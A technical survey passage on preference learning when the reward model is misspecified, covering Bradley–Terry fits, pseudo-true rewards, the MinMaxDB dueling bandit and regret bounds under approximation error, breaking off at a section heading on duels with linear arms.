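# Preference learning algorithms when the reward model is wrong: realizability, misspecification and what guarantees remain

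## What a preference learner assumes, and what it learns when the assumption fails

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that works from comparisons instead of scores. A person picks one of two options, and an algorithm learns from many such picks which options to offer. This suits tasks where people find it easier to choose than to give a number. Engineers use it to rank search results, recommend products, rate chess players and train language models to give answers that people like.

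Many of these algorithms have mathematical guarantees, most of which assume *realizability*, which means that the set of models the algorithm searches contains the one that produces people's choices. Hardly anyone expects this to hold exactly. When it fails, the learner is *misspecified*. It still returns an answer, so we need to work out which answer it returns, how bad that answer can be, and which guarantees still hold.

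### One comparison

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. The question is the *context*, x. An annotator reads two responses, one of two sentences (Short) and one of a paragraph (Medium), and picks Medium. Another annotator might have picked Short, so one comparison is a noisy observation of an underlying probability. Suppose annotators pick Medium over Short 75% of the time.

The usual model gives each response a number, its *reward* r(x, y), and supposes that only the difference of rewards matters:

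Pr(y beats y′ | x) = g( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

The increasing function g is the *link function*. With the logistic link, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), the model is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Zermelo described in 1928 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. A 75% win rate then means a reward difference of ln 3, about 1.10. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the win probabilities.

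A preference learner can search only a limited set of reward functions, called a *reward class*, such as weighted sums of a few features or the functions that one neural network can compute.

Some learners don't use rewards. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses a *preference matrix*, whose entry for options i and j is twice the probability that i beats j, minus one. The entry is 0 for an even match, 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss; for Medium against Short it is 0.5. The learner searches a class of functions that map contexts to such matrices.

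A learner that picks the pairs itself each round is a *dueling bandit*. The usual measure of its performance over T rounds is *regret*, the total shortfall against some benchmark. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) defines the regret of each round as the reward of the best option minus the average reward of the two options played. Saha and Krishnamurthy's setting has no rewards, so they use the average margin by which the strongest opponent, knowing the true matrix and the learner's probabilities, would beat the learner's two picks.

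When there is no context, the dominant strategy, as Saha and Krishnamurthy note, is *optimism*: the learner keeps a range of plausible values for whatever it does not know and favours the options that could still turn out best. Three other devices can also help turn comparisons into choices:

- A *regression oracle* predicts the outcome of each comparison. Its total squared error stays close to that of the best single function in the class.
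- A *classification oracle* searches a set of policies, a policy being a rule that assigns an option to each context, and returns the one with the best record on weighted past data.
- *Posterior sampling* starts from a prior over reward functions, updates it by Bayes' rule, draws one function at random and acts as if that one were true.

The first two are *oracles* because the theory takes them as given subroutines and asks only what a learner can build on top.

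### Two ways to be wrong

Ben Yahmed and colleagues state as separate conditions that the true average reward belongs to the reward class and that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to that reward. Either condition can fail while the other holds. If the reward class is too small, a correct reward function exists but the learner can't represent it, and a bigger network may fix this. A bigger network doesn't help if there is no reward function for which the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.

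When does a Bradley–Terry reward exist? Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect the classical answers. The simplest, from Good in 1955, is that odds must multiply: the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A has to beat C 84.5% of the time. An equivalent test on any three options is that the two ways round the cycle are equally likely:

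Pr(A beats B) · Pr(B beats C) · Pr(C beats A) = Pr(A beats C) · Pr(C beats B) · Pr(B beats A)

Luce's 1959 choice axiom leads to the same model from choices among larger sets. It requires the relative odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available.

If A beats C only 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model is false, though some other link might still fit. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, the obvious alternative, uses the normal distribution function as its link and predicts 85.3%, which is further off. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit real data very similarly. No reward function with an increasing link can fit a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because A's reward would have to exceed itself. Pooling annotators who disagree can also make the Bradley–Terry model false, even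 when each annotator follows it.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) relates the same condition to how a dataset is built. If, given the context, the winning response comes from one source with distribution p₊ and the losing response comes independently from another with distribution p₋, then a Bradley–Terry reward exists and equals log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) ). Conversely, for any Bradley–Terry preferences, some pair of independent sources reproduces them. The paper therefore treats data in which someone made the winner by editing the loser as a warning sign, though a dataset can violate the independence and still have a Bradley–Terry reward.

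Learners that use preference matrices can handle cyclic preferences, because a matrix can represent cycles. But the class of functions they search may still be too small to contain the true one. Saha and Krishnamurthy rule this out by assuming that the class contains the function that maps each context to its true average preference matrix.

### How wrong, and compared with what

With a third answer to the kettle question, the possible measures of error give different results. Suppose this answer, Long, is two pages, and the true rewards are 0 for Short, ln 3 for Medium and −ln 3 for Long. These numbers are only illustrative. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, so Medium beats Short 75% of the time, Short beats Long 75% of the time, and Medium beats Long 90% of the time. But the learner's reward class contains only multiples of length, r = θ × length, with lengths 0, 1 and 2, so no value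 of θ ranks Medium strictly first. In the data, 90% of the comparisons are between Short and Medium, 10% are between Medium and Long, and none are between Short and Long.

The size of the misspecification, ε, is the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the class. Both ε and which member is nearest depend on the choice of distance measure.

*Uniform error* is the largest gap between true and modelled probability over all pairs, including pairs that nobody compares. The nearest member by this measure gives the longer of two adjacent answers a 42.5% chance of winning, and ε is 0.325.

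*Mean-square error on the data* averages the squared gap, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Under this measure, the nearest member gives the longer answer a 68.5% chance of winning, and the root-mean-square ε is 0.195.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average penalty, in log-probability, for predicting q when the truth is p:

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q))

Averaged over the same data it again selects 68.5%, with ε about 0.084.

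The uniform measure therefore gives a negative θ, which favours Short. The two measures taken on the data give a positive θ, which favours Long, the worst of the three answers.

A bound on one measure of error does not always imply a bound on another. KL divergence is at least twice the squared gap (Pinsker's inequality), so a small KL error guarantees a small mean-square error on the same data. Neither guarantees a small uniform error. If Medium against Long made up 1% of the comparisons instead of 10%, the root-mean-square ε would fall to 0.065 and the uniform ε would stay at 0.325. This limits Pukdee and colleagues' finite-sample bound for a class that may not contain the target reward, because its misspecification term is a mean-square error on the data. To cover other pairs, they divide that term by a "connectivity" factor, which is small when the data contain little information about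 the pairs that matter later, and add a term for how far the best fit is from the truth on those pairs.

The benchmark matters as much as the measure. Take a learner that fits the data above and from then on always gives Long:

| Benchmark | Answer it selects | True reward | Learner's shortfall per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | Medium | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Best policy in the set {always Short, always Long} | Short | 0 | 1.10 |
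| Member of the class that best predicts the data | Long | −1.10 | 0 |

An *agnostic* guarantee compares the learner with the best member of a class, without assuming that the class contains the truth. What it promises depends on whether the class contains predictors or policies. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the term for prediction, where the learner's loss must come close to that of the best predictor in the class. For a finite class, they show that averaging the successive predictions of a Bayesian mixture brings the expected excess log loss below log(class size)/T, even if the class does not contain the truth. A learner that always gives Long can meet this standard perfectly, but it fails the one used by Saha and Krishnamurthy, who compare the learner with the best policy in a set. They also point out that, without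 realizability, no learner can in general drive its average best-response regret to zero, whereas low regret against a fixed set of policies is always achievable.

Realizability is what turns good prediction into knowledge of the truth, and for squared error the step is short. Let f* be the true mean outcome and L(f) the expected squared error of a predictor f. Then L(f) − L(f*) is exactly the mean-square distance from f to f*. When f* is in the class, as Foster and Rakhlin assume for this step, f* is also the best member, so a predictor that does as well as the best member has found f*. When f* lies outside,

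mean-square distance to the truth = excess loss over the best member + ε²

and more data shrinks only the excess loss.

### Where a Bradley–Terry fit ends up

Most people fit the Bradley–Terry model by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the reward function in the class that makes the observed picks most probable. It takes only a few lines to derive what this converges to under misspecification.

For each context and pair of responses, let w be the share of the data that compares that pair, whoever wins. These shares form the *comparison distribution*. Let p be the true probability that y beats y′, and let q = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) be the probability under a candidate reward r. With unlimited data, the average negative log-likelihood of r is

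L(r) = Σ w [ −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q) ]

where the sum runs over contexts and pairs. The bracket is the cross-entropy of p and q, which splits into the entropy of p, written H(p), and a KL divergence:

L(r) = Σ w H(p) + Σ w KL(p‖q)

Because the entropy sum does not involve r, minimising L(r) is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the modelled ones, averaged over the comparison distribution. Pukdee and colleagues prove this, and the minimiser is called the *pseudo-true reward*. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, involves the same minimisation.

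If the class contains a correct reward, the KL sum can reach zero, and the fit recovers the true probabilities on every pair that the data cover. Otherwise it settles on a compromise. When each response has its own free reward, setting the derivative of L to zero shows what kind:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − pᵢⱼ ] = 0 for every response i

Each response's expected number of wins under the model equals its true expected number of wins, even where the model's probabilities for individual match-ups are wrong. The length-only class has one parameter, so there is only one condition to satisfy. In the kettle example, that condition makes the fitted probability the weighted average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.685.

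Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data. They started from preferences that obey the Bradley–Terry model and added small cycles of three responses, chosen so that nobody's expected wins changed. The pseudo-true reward therefore stayed where it was while the preferences stopped being Bradley–Terry. They trained a small neural network on 128 to 131,072 comparisons of each kind:

| Data | Error in rewards, smallest to largest sample | Error in pairwise probabilities, smallest to largest sample |
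|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.242 → 0.098 | 0.069 → 0.028 |
| With added cycles | 0.253 → 0.073 | 0.102 → 0.066 |

The learned rewards approached the same target with and without cycles. The predicted probabilities remained much less accurate with cycles, but they were still improving at the largest sample size, so not all of the 0.066 error is due to misspecification. Because the experiment holds the comparison distribution fixed, it confirms which target the fit approaches but cannot show that target changing with the distribution.

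This result is an instance of the general theory in White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Under regularity conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a wrong model converges to the parameter closest to the truth in KL divergence, provided there is only one. In Bradley–Terry models, the closest fit is unique on the compared pairs if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Uniqueness is not guaranteed for neural networks.

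Similar results hold for Bayesian learners. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under conditions on the model and prior, the posterior concentrates near the points allowed by the prior that are closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. When several points tie, the posterior need not settle on any of them. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives an example in which the posterior never converges in any sense, which is a problem for a method that acts on samples from it.

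### The same preferences, a different answer

The shares w remain in the final formula. With a correct class they hardly matter in the limit, because one reward function makes every KL term zero at once. When the class is wrong, no reward function in it can do this, and the shares determine how the learner trades off errors on different pairs. Changing which pairs people compare then changes the learned reward, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences.

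Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Whoever decides which comparisons to collect can then make any of the three rank first. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fit gives the options equal rewards. If A–B and B–C each appear 15 times as often as C–A, the fitted rewards become 2 ln 2 for A, ln 2 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when A actually wins 30% of the time. It still matches each option's average number of wins, which for A is 10.8 per 31 comparisons. B ranks first if A–B is the rare pair instead, and C ranks first if B–C is.

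When the model is correct, a poor choice of comparisons slows the learner down but doesn't change which rewards it converges to. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that maximum likelihood finds the right rewards under general fixed comparison designs. The error on a given pair depends on how well the comparison graph connects the two items and on how well connected the graph is overall.

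*Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) turns this contrast into a definition for regression in general. It calls a fitted quantity well-specified if it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. In preference learning, the inputs are contexts and pairs, and the response is the winner. The definition suggests that one can check for misspecification without knowing the truth, by reweighting the data by pair, refitting, and seeing whether the rewards change by more than sampling noise. In the paper's regression of homeless counts across Los Angeles census tracts, one coefficient changed sign as the weight shifted from one end of an input variable's range to the other. Finding no change is weaker evidence than finding one, because other weights might have revealed a problem.

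One can also define a best fit that does not depend on how often each pair appears. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes the log-odds of every pair and finds the rewards whose differences match them best in unweighted least squares. This fit is well defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, and on the cycle above it returns three equal rewards. However, it requires a usable estimate for every pair, including the rare ones. It also does not make the model true, and weighting every pair equally is still a choice of weights.

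When the learner picks its own comparisons, its choices change the target it is fitting. In the kettle example with the length-only class, suppose the learner compares its current favourite with Medium in every round and refits to all the data so far. When 90% of the comparisons are Short–Medium, its favourite is Long, so it collects more Medium–Long comparisons. Once the Short–Medium share drops below 8/13, about 62%, θ turns negative and the favourite becomes Short, which pushes the share back up. In the long run, θ tends to zero and the favourite, which is never Medium, keeps switching between Short in about eight of every thirteen rounds and Long in the other five.

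## A dueling bandit that calls a regression oracle

Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, picks its own comparisons, like the learner at the end of the kettle example. It calls a regression oracle to predict the winner of each comparison, then solves a small optimisation problem to decide which comparison to make. It needs realizability, but the proof uses that assumption in only one line, so one can allow an error of size ε there and trace its effect on the final guarantee.

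### One round of MinMaxDB

There are K options. In each round:

1. A context arrives, and the oracle predicts the preference matrix Ŷ, that is, the margin of every pair.
2. The learner finds probabilities p over the options that satisfy, for every option i,

   Σⱼ Ŷ[i,j] p[j] + 2/(γ p[i]) ≤ 5K/γ

3. It draws two options independently from p and asks for a comparison.
4. It passes the outcome, +1 or −1, to the oracle as a new data point.

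The sum in step 2 is the margin by which option i should beat a random draw from p. The inequality keeps this margin small because an opponent could otherwise exploit the learner by always playing i. The other term keeps p[i] from getting too small, so an option that should lose to a random draw from p by a margin m still gets a probability of at least 2/(5K + γm). Although γ is called the exploration rate, a larger γ means less exploration.

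In the kettle example, suppose the oracle has the true margins: Medium beats Short by 0.5, Short beats Long by 0.5, and Medium beats Long by 0.8. With γ = 100, one solution gives Medium a probability of 90%, Short 6% and Long 4%. An opponent who always replies with Medium beats this mixture by only 0.06 on average. In 81% of rounds the learner compares Medium with itself, which adds no regret but provides no information.

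A solution exists whenever γ is at least 2K. If the opponent had to reveal a mixture first, the learner could copy it, and two identical mixtures have an average margin of zero. By the minimax theorem, the learner can do just as well moving first. The 5K/γ arises because the learner copies the mixture but spreads a small share of the probability evenly over all options, so that none gets too little. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that a computer can solve the problem in time polynomial in K.

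### From prediction error to regret

Their benchmark is best-response regret, the margin by which the strongest opponent would beat the learner. Let f* be the true matrix for the current context and q the opponent's mixture. The opponent's margin is the predicted margin of q over p plus a correction for the error in Ŷ. By the inequality in step 2, the predicted part is at most

5K/γ − (2/γ) Σᵢ q[i]/p[i]

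For the correction, write e for the error on the pair (i, j). The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

q[i]·|e| ≤ (γ/4) p[i] e² + q[i]²/(γ p[i])

Multiply by p[j] and sum over all pairs. The first term on the right becomes γ/4 times the expected squared error on the pair that the learner actually plays. The second is at most (1/γ) Σᵢ q[i]/p[i], which the negative term above more than cancels. So in every round

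opponent's margin ≤ (γ/4) · (expected squared error on the pair played) + 5K/γ

Saha and Krishnamurthy reach the same inequality by a minimax argument. It holds for any predictions and any true matrix, even if an adversary chooses a new matrix every round, so the proof has not needed realizability so far. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) make the same observation in *Beyond UCB* about SquareCB, the method that MinMaxDB adapts from the setting where a learner chooses one action and sees its reward.

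Now sum over T rounds. If D is the total expected squared distance between predictions and truth on the pairs played, then

regret ≤ (γ/4) D + 5KT/γ

The last step is to bound D. Let Reg be the maximum amount by which the oracle's total squared error can exceed that of the best function in the class. Under realizability, D is at most Reg, so setting γ = √(20KT/Reg) gives a regret of at most √(5KT·Reg).

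In our example, K = 10 options, T = 1,000,000 rounds and Reg = 20. For a finite class, Reg is at most twice the logarithm of the number of functions, so a class of about 22,000 functions has a Reg of at most about 20. The regret bound is then about 31,600, or 0.03 per round, compared with a worst possible regret of 1 per round.

### The line that needs realizability

The oracle's guarantee is about predicting noisy wins and losses, while D measures the distance to the true margins. The squared-error identity from the previous section connects the two. Applied round by round, it gives, for any fixed function g in the class,

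D ≤ Reg + (total expected squared distance from g to f* on the pairs played)

If the class contains f*, setting g = f* makes the last term zero, so D ≤ Reg. The proof uses realizability only here. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that their theorem needs only D ≤ Reg, so it can also cover preferences that drift over time, provided they stay in the class and drift slowly enough for an oracle to track them.

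The guarantee must also hold for pairs the learner chooses based on earlier outcomes, so a regression method proven accurate only on a fixed, randomly drawn dataset does not automatically qualify.

### Allowing an error of ε

Suppose instead that some g in the class is within ε of the truth for every context and pair. Here ε is on the matrix scale, where errors are twice as large as on the probability scale: ε = 0.05 means that g gets every win probability right to within 2.5 percentage points. The extra term is then at most ε²T, so

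D ≤ Reg + ε²T

With γ = √(20KT/(Reg + ε²T)), the regret is at most

√( 5KT (Reg + ε²T) ) ≤ √(5KT·Reg) + √5 · ε√K·T

This requires γ to be at least 2K, as before. Saha and Krishnamurthy don't state a misspecified version, but *Beyond UCB* has one of the same form for SquareCB, where the regret against any policy is at most 2√(KT·Reg) + 5ε√K·T.

The first part of the bound grows like √T and the second like T, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret per round tends to zero. In the running example, ε = 0.05 adds about 354,000 to the original bound of 31,600. (The unsplit formula is slightly tighter and gives 355,000 in total.) An error of 0.05 in the predictions can therefore become a loss of about 0.35 per round. With 80 options, √(5K) is 20 and the same ε makes the bound larger than T. The bound is then useless, because regret can never exceed T.

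Misspecification dominates once ε²T exceeds Reg, which here takes only 8,000 rounds. After that, a larger class is often better. At a million rounds ε²T is 2,500, so a larger class that removes the error entirely is no worse as long as its Reg is at most 2,520. For linear classes with d features, Saha and Krishnamurthy cite an oracle with Reg at most d log(T/d), which stays below that limit with 300 features. If there is no context, the learner can avoid misspecification altogether by using all possible matrices, but its regret is then of order √(K³T), up to logarithms.

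All of this assumes that someone set γ with the right ε in mind. Here are the bounds for the same example when they guess:

| γ tuned for | Bound if the class contains the truth | Bound if ε is really 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 31,600 | 2,008,000 |
| ε = 0.025 | 92,600 | 441,000 |
| ε = 0.05 | 179,000 | 355,000 |
| ε = 0.1 | 355,000 | 443,000 |

A guess that is off by a factor of two in either direction raises the regret bound by about 25%. Ignoring misspecification is much worse. The learner stops exploring too early, a large γ multiplies the small prediction errors, and the bound is twice the maximum possible regret. Allowing for misspecification that isn't there also raises the bound substantially, as the middle column shows.

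A useless bound doesn't prove that the algorithm behaves badly, but a simulation of a similar algorithm suggests that it can. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) simulates a learner with two actions and a context x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 has an average reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always has an average reward of 0.5. The learner runs FALCON+, which also explores less over time, and at the end of each epoch it fits a linear model to that epoch's data.

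The linear model is wrong, but it can still lead to the right choices. On evenly spread data, the best line for action 1 is 1.5x − 0.25, which crosses 0.5 exactly where it should. But a learner using this line then plays action 1 almost only where its reward is high, so the next fit is nearly flat and too high. The learner then plays action 1 in the wrong places, which spreads out the data and restores the good fit. In the paper's 50 simulations, performance swung between very good and very bad from one epoch to the next, and average regret fell at first and then rose again.

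### A class that contains only ties

A better analysis of MinMaxDB cannot remove the part that grows with T, as a small example of ours shows. There are two options, and the first always beats the second by a margin δ. The class contains a single function, which predicts a tie, so ε = δ.

The oracle predicts a tie in every round, and its regret is zero because no other predictor in the class could do better. Given that prediction, the inequality in step 2 requires the learner to play each option with probability at least 20%, whatever γ is. If the learner plays them equally often, it loses δ/2 per round forever, and even the most favourable solution to the inequality loses δ/5 per round.

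The problem would not show up in the oracle's squared error. Outcomes are +1 or −1 and the prediction is 0, so this error is exactly 1 in every round, whether the options are evenly matched or one of them always wins. Someone counting wins would notice the problem quickly, but MinMaxDB learns from outcomes only through the oracle.

This makes a loss proportional to ε unavoidable for MinMaxDB, but leaves open whether the factor √K is needed. Suppose there are K equally common contexts, and in each a different option beats all the others by δ, while the others tie. The class still contains only ties, so the learner uses the same mixture in every context. On average it picks the winner with probability 1/K and loses δ(1 − 1/K) per round. But most of its duels don't involve the winner, and the prediction of a tie is correct for those. The root-mean-square error on the pairs played is therefore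 at most δ√(2(K−1))/K, and the loss is at least √((K−1)/2) times that error.

So the factor √K reflects a real loss if ε means the average error on the pairs played, which is all the derivation above requires. With 10 options, the learner in the example loses at least 2.1 times ε per round, while the factor in the bound is 7.1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a similar but general result for ordinary contextual bandits. For every K, they construct a problem where learners whose choices depend on the context only through functions in the class lose, per round, at least a constant times √K times the average error. If ε is the worst-case error instead, the loss also depends on the dimension of the class, which matters for linear rewards.

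### When nobody knows ε

In practice ε is unknown, and it is hard to estimate from the data because misspecification looks much like noise. This problem has two solutions for ordinary contextual bandits, where the learner sees a reward for each action it takes.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) runs about log T copies of a SquareCB-type learner, each tuned for a different ε (e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on). For a million rounds that is 13 copies. A master algorithm picks which copy acts in each round and gradually favours the ones that do well. A copy that rarely acts also rarely learns, so the best copy might never do well enough to be favoured. To prevent this, the paper uses a master whose own regret bound includes a negative term that grows when it has neglected the best copy, and this term cancels the harm. The cancellation works without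 knowing ε because neglect increases only the regret from estimation, not the regret from misspecification. The regret for K actions is of order √(KT·Reg·log T) + ε√K·T, so not knowing ε multiplies only the first term, by √(log T). This ε is also less strict than the uniform one, since it averages over the contexts that occur and takes the worst case only over actions.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a single learner, with no master algorithm. Their analysis of FALCON+ shows that regret falls as if the model were correct for as long as the learner's exploration is large compared with ε. Around the point where the two are comparable, the loss per round is of order ε√K, and afterwards it may rise. Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, therefore checks whether total reward has dropped below what a correct model would allow. If it has, the learner returns to the earlier action probabilities with the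 best guaranteed reward and keeps them permanently, so it stops improving. Safe-FALCON doesn't need a guess at ε, and it eliminated the rise in regret in the two-action simulation.

No dueling version of either method seems to have been published. Later work has extended the guarantees under misspecification to other settings where the learner still observes rewards. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers learners that call an offline regression oracle, and *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) covers learners that choose several actions at once.

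The transfer probably won't be routine, because both methods evaluate a learner by the rewards it collects, and MinMaxDB's outcomes can't be used this way. MinMaxDB draws both options from the same mixture, so by symmetry its average outcome is zero however good or bad the mixture is. A master would get the same average from every copy, and an alarm would never go off. Two copies could duel each other, but then choosing a copy is itself a dueling problem, possibly with cycles. Another idea is to compete only with a fixed set of policies instead of the true optimum, but Saha and Krishnamurthy give evidence that the known oracle-based methods for doing so don't carry over to duels either.

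The closest result for duels concerns corrupted labels. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) assume a correct linear reward exists but let an adversary flip up to C outcomes after seeing which pair the learner chose and which option won. Their learner fits rewards by maximum likelihood and gives less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about, because a false label does the most damage there. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order (d√T + dC)/κ, where d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the link function.

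This also covers misspecification indirectly. An adversary who flips labels with the right probabilities can make outcomes from a linear model look like outcomes from any truth within ε of it, and needs only about εT/2 flips, or 25,000 in the running example. Given ε, or a decent upper bound on it, the learner therefore has a guarantee, with d/κ in place of √K.

If C is unknown, Di and colleagues ask the user to choose a tolerance. The tolerance then replaces C in the regret bound, but there is no useful guarantee if the true number of flips exceeds it. A tolerance of √T, here 1,000, doesn't worsen the rate, but 25,000 flips would far exceed it. They also cite a proof that, against an adversary this strong, no algorithm can be near-optimal on clean data and still keep regret sublinear when the number of flips is well above √T. This setting is much harder than the one Foster and colleagues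 study. However, the proof assumes an adversary, and a fixed modelling error is not one, so the result doesn't settle whether a dueling learner could adapt to ε.

Most of the theory of dueling bandits currently assumes that the reward model is correctly specified. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) replaces linear rewards with a neural network. Its regret bound includes an approximation error that grows with T, but the analysis requires a network wide enough to make this error negligible. It still assumes that the link function is correct, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues made the same assumption in September 2026.

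### Dropping Bradley–Terry does not drop realizability

MinMaxDB doesn't use a reward model, but its function class can still be too small. For example, if each entry of the preference matrix is a weighted sum of a few features of the question, the class can represent cyclic preferences but may not be able to fit a preference that flips abruptly when the question passes a certain length.

General-preference learners for language models also assume realizability. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward with a function P(x, a, b), the probability that people prefer response a to response b for prompt x. The goal is a policy that no rival policy beats when both are penalized for moving away from the starting model.

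They have evidence that the extra freedom helps. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data, then tested how often each picked the better of two responses on RewardBench. The general model scored 94.8% on the reasoning questions, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley–Terry model. On the hard chat questions, the scores were 65.2% and 65.0%. The result suggests that the Bradley–Terry form was part of the problem on some tasks. It can't show that the larger class contains people's true preferences, which their theory assumes.

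The paper's offline algorithm, which works from a fixed dataset, relies on the assumption when it chooses a set of candidate preference functions. It finds the function that best fits the data, keeps every function in the class that makes similar predictions on that data, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance over these candidates. If the true function is in the class, it is very probably among the candidates, so the policy's worst case is a safe estimate of its true performance. With n comparisons, the policy falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times √(C·log(class size)/n), leaving out the confidence level. Here C is a coverage coefficient, unrelated to flipped labels, that is large when the data contain little about the responses the ideal policy would give.

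If the true function is outside the class, it can't be among the candidates, and the worst case over them may be too optimistic. A repair similar to the one for MinMaxDB is to fit by squared error and widen the candidate set by an amount of order ε²n, so that it includes the nearest function in the class. The shortfall then has a floor of order ε√C, however much data there is. This is our sketch, not a theorem from the paper, but the floor has the same form as ε√K, with the coverage C replacing the number of options K.

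For language models that floor could be very high. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two models from the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, and conclude that C probably becomes extremely large in realistic cases. They therefore use an online algorithm, which collects new comparisons during training. These comparisons improve coverage but don't bring the true preference function any closer to the class.

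## How much a small modelling error costs with linear rewards and inconsistent sources

With a million options, the factor √K in MinMaxDB's bound is 1,000, and even a small modelling error makes the bound useless. A learner can avoid this factor if it knows something about the options. Suppose each option, or *arm*, comes with a vector a of d features, such as an answer's length and reading level, and the reward is nearly a weighted sum of them:

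r(a) = θ·a + Δ(a), where |Δ(a)| ≤ ε for every arm

We start with the setting where the learner plays one arm per round and sees a noisy reward, because the theory is simplest there, and then move to duels. The learner knows the features but not the weights θ or the errors Δ. The best known regret bounds are of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds do not depend on the number of arms, but their second term grows linearly with T.

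### Why the error grows by √d

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves this bound for an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase, the algorithm plays a few well-chosen arms, fits θ by least squares and eliminates the arms whose estimated reward is clearly too low. Each phase is about twice as long as the one before.

"Well-chosen" has an exact meaning here. Let ρ(a) be the share of plays that arm a gets, and let G be the sum of ρ(a)·aaᵀ over all arms. Some choice of at most 4d log log d + 16 arms makes bᵀG⁻¹b at most 2d for every arm b, including those the learner never plays. Leaving noise aside, the modelling errors on the played arms then shift the estimate for b by

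|Σ ρ(a) Δ(a) bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε Σ ρ(a) |bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε √(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε√(2d)

In the worst case, many small errors all push the estimate for b in the same direction. The arm with the highest estimate therefore has a reward at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) below that of the best arm.

Ordinary prediction avoids this problem. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if the test arms come from the same distribution as the n training arms, the mean-square error is of order d/n + ε², so d does not multiply ε². A small average error isn't enough for finding the best arm, because the learner needs a good estimate at one particular arm, which it may hardly have played.

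### One good arm among a million

No algorithm can remove the second term in general. The proof uses the fact that a d-dimensional space can hold far more than d nearly orthogonal directions when d is large. Lattimore and colleagues take K unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most √(8 log K/(d−1)) in absolute value. In our example, with d = 1,001 and a million arms, this bound is 0.33.

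One arm, a*, has reward δ, and all the others have reward 0. The linear model with θ = δa* predicts the reward of a* exactly and predicts a reward between −0.33δ and 0.33δ for every other arm. Its predictions are therefore within ε of the true rewards if δ is about 3.0ε.

A learner that knew θ would find a* at once, but a similar model exists for every other arm. Until the learner plays the good arm, it sees only zeros plus noise, whichever arm that is. The model θ = 0 fits these observations perfectly, so the learner cannot tell from the fit that anything is wrong. It can only try the arms one by one. If the rewards were exactly linear, 1,001 suitable arms would be enough to determine all million rewards.

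Even a learner that tries a new arm every round spends, on average, 75% of the first 500,000 rounds without having found a*, so it loses at least 2.2ε per round over that period. Ignoring noise again, the upper bound guarantees that about 7,755 well-chosen arms are enough to find one within 92ε of the best. Both results scale with √d, but here they differ by a factor of 30 because of the constants and √(log K).

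If the number of arms K is finite, the loss doesn't last forever, because a learner can ignore the features and treat the arms as unrelated, with regret of order √(KT) over T rounds. With a million arms and ε = 0.05, this beats a loss of 3ε per round only after about 44 million rounds, ignoring constants. With infinitely many arms, the loss can last forever. If one arm has reward ε and the rest have reward 0, the learner may never find it.

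The construction goes back to *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). In its problem, a series of two-way choices leads to exponentially many outcomes, only one of which has a reward. Linear functions of the features approximate the value of every policy, but finding a good policy can still take exponentially many attempts, even if the learner knows where each choice leads. Random unit vectors work as features, so Du and colleagues argue that the difficulty is not pathological. Their argument doesn't cover the rewards, and having one good arm among a million equally bad ones is still unusual.

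### The same arms in duels

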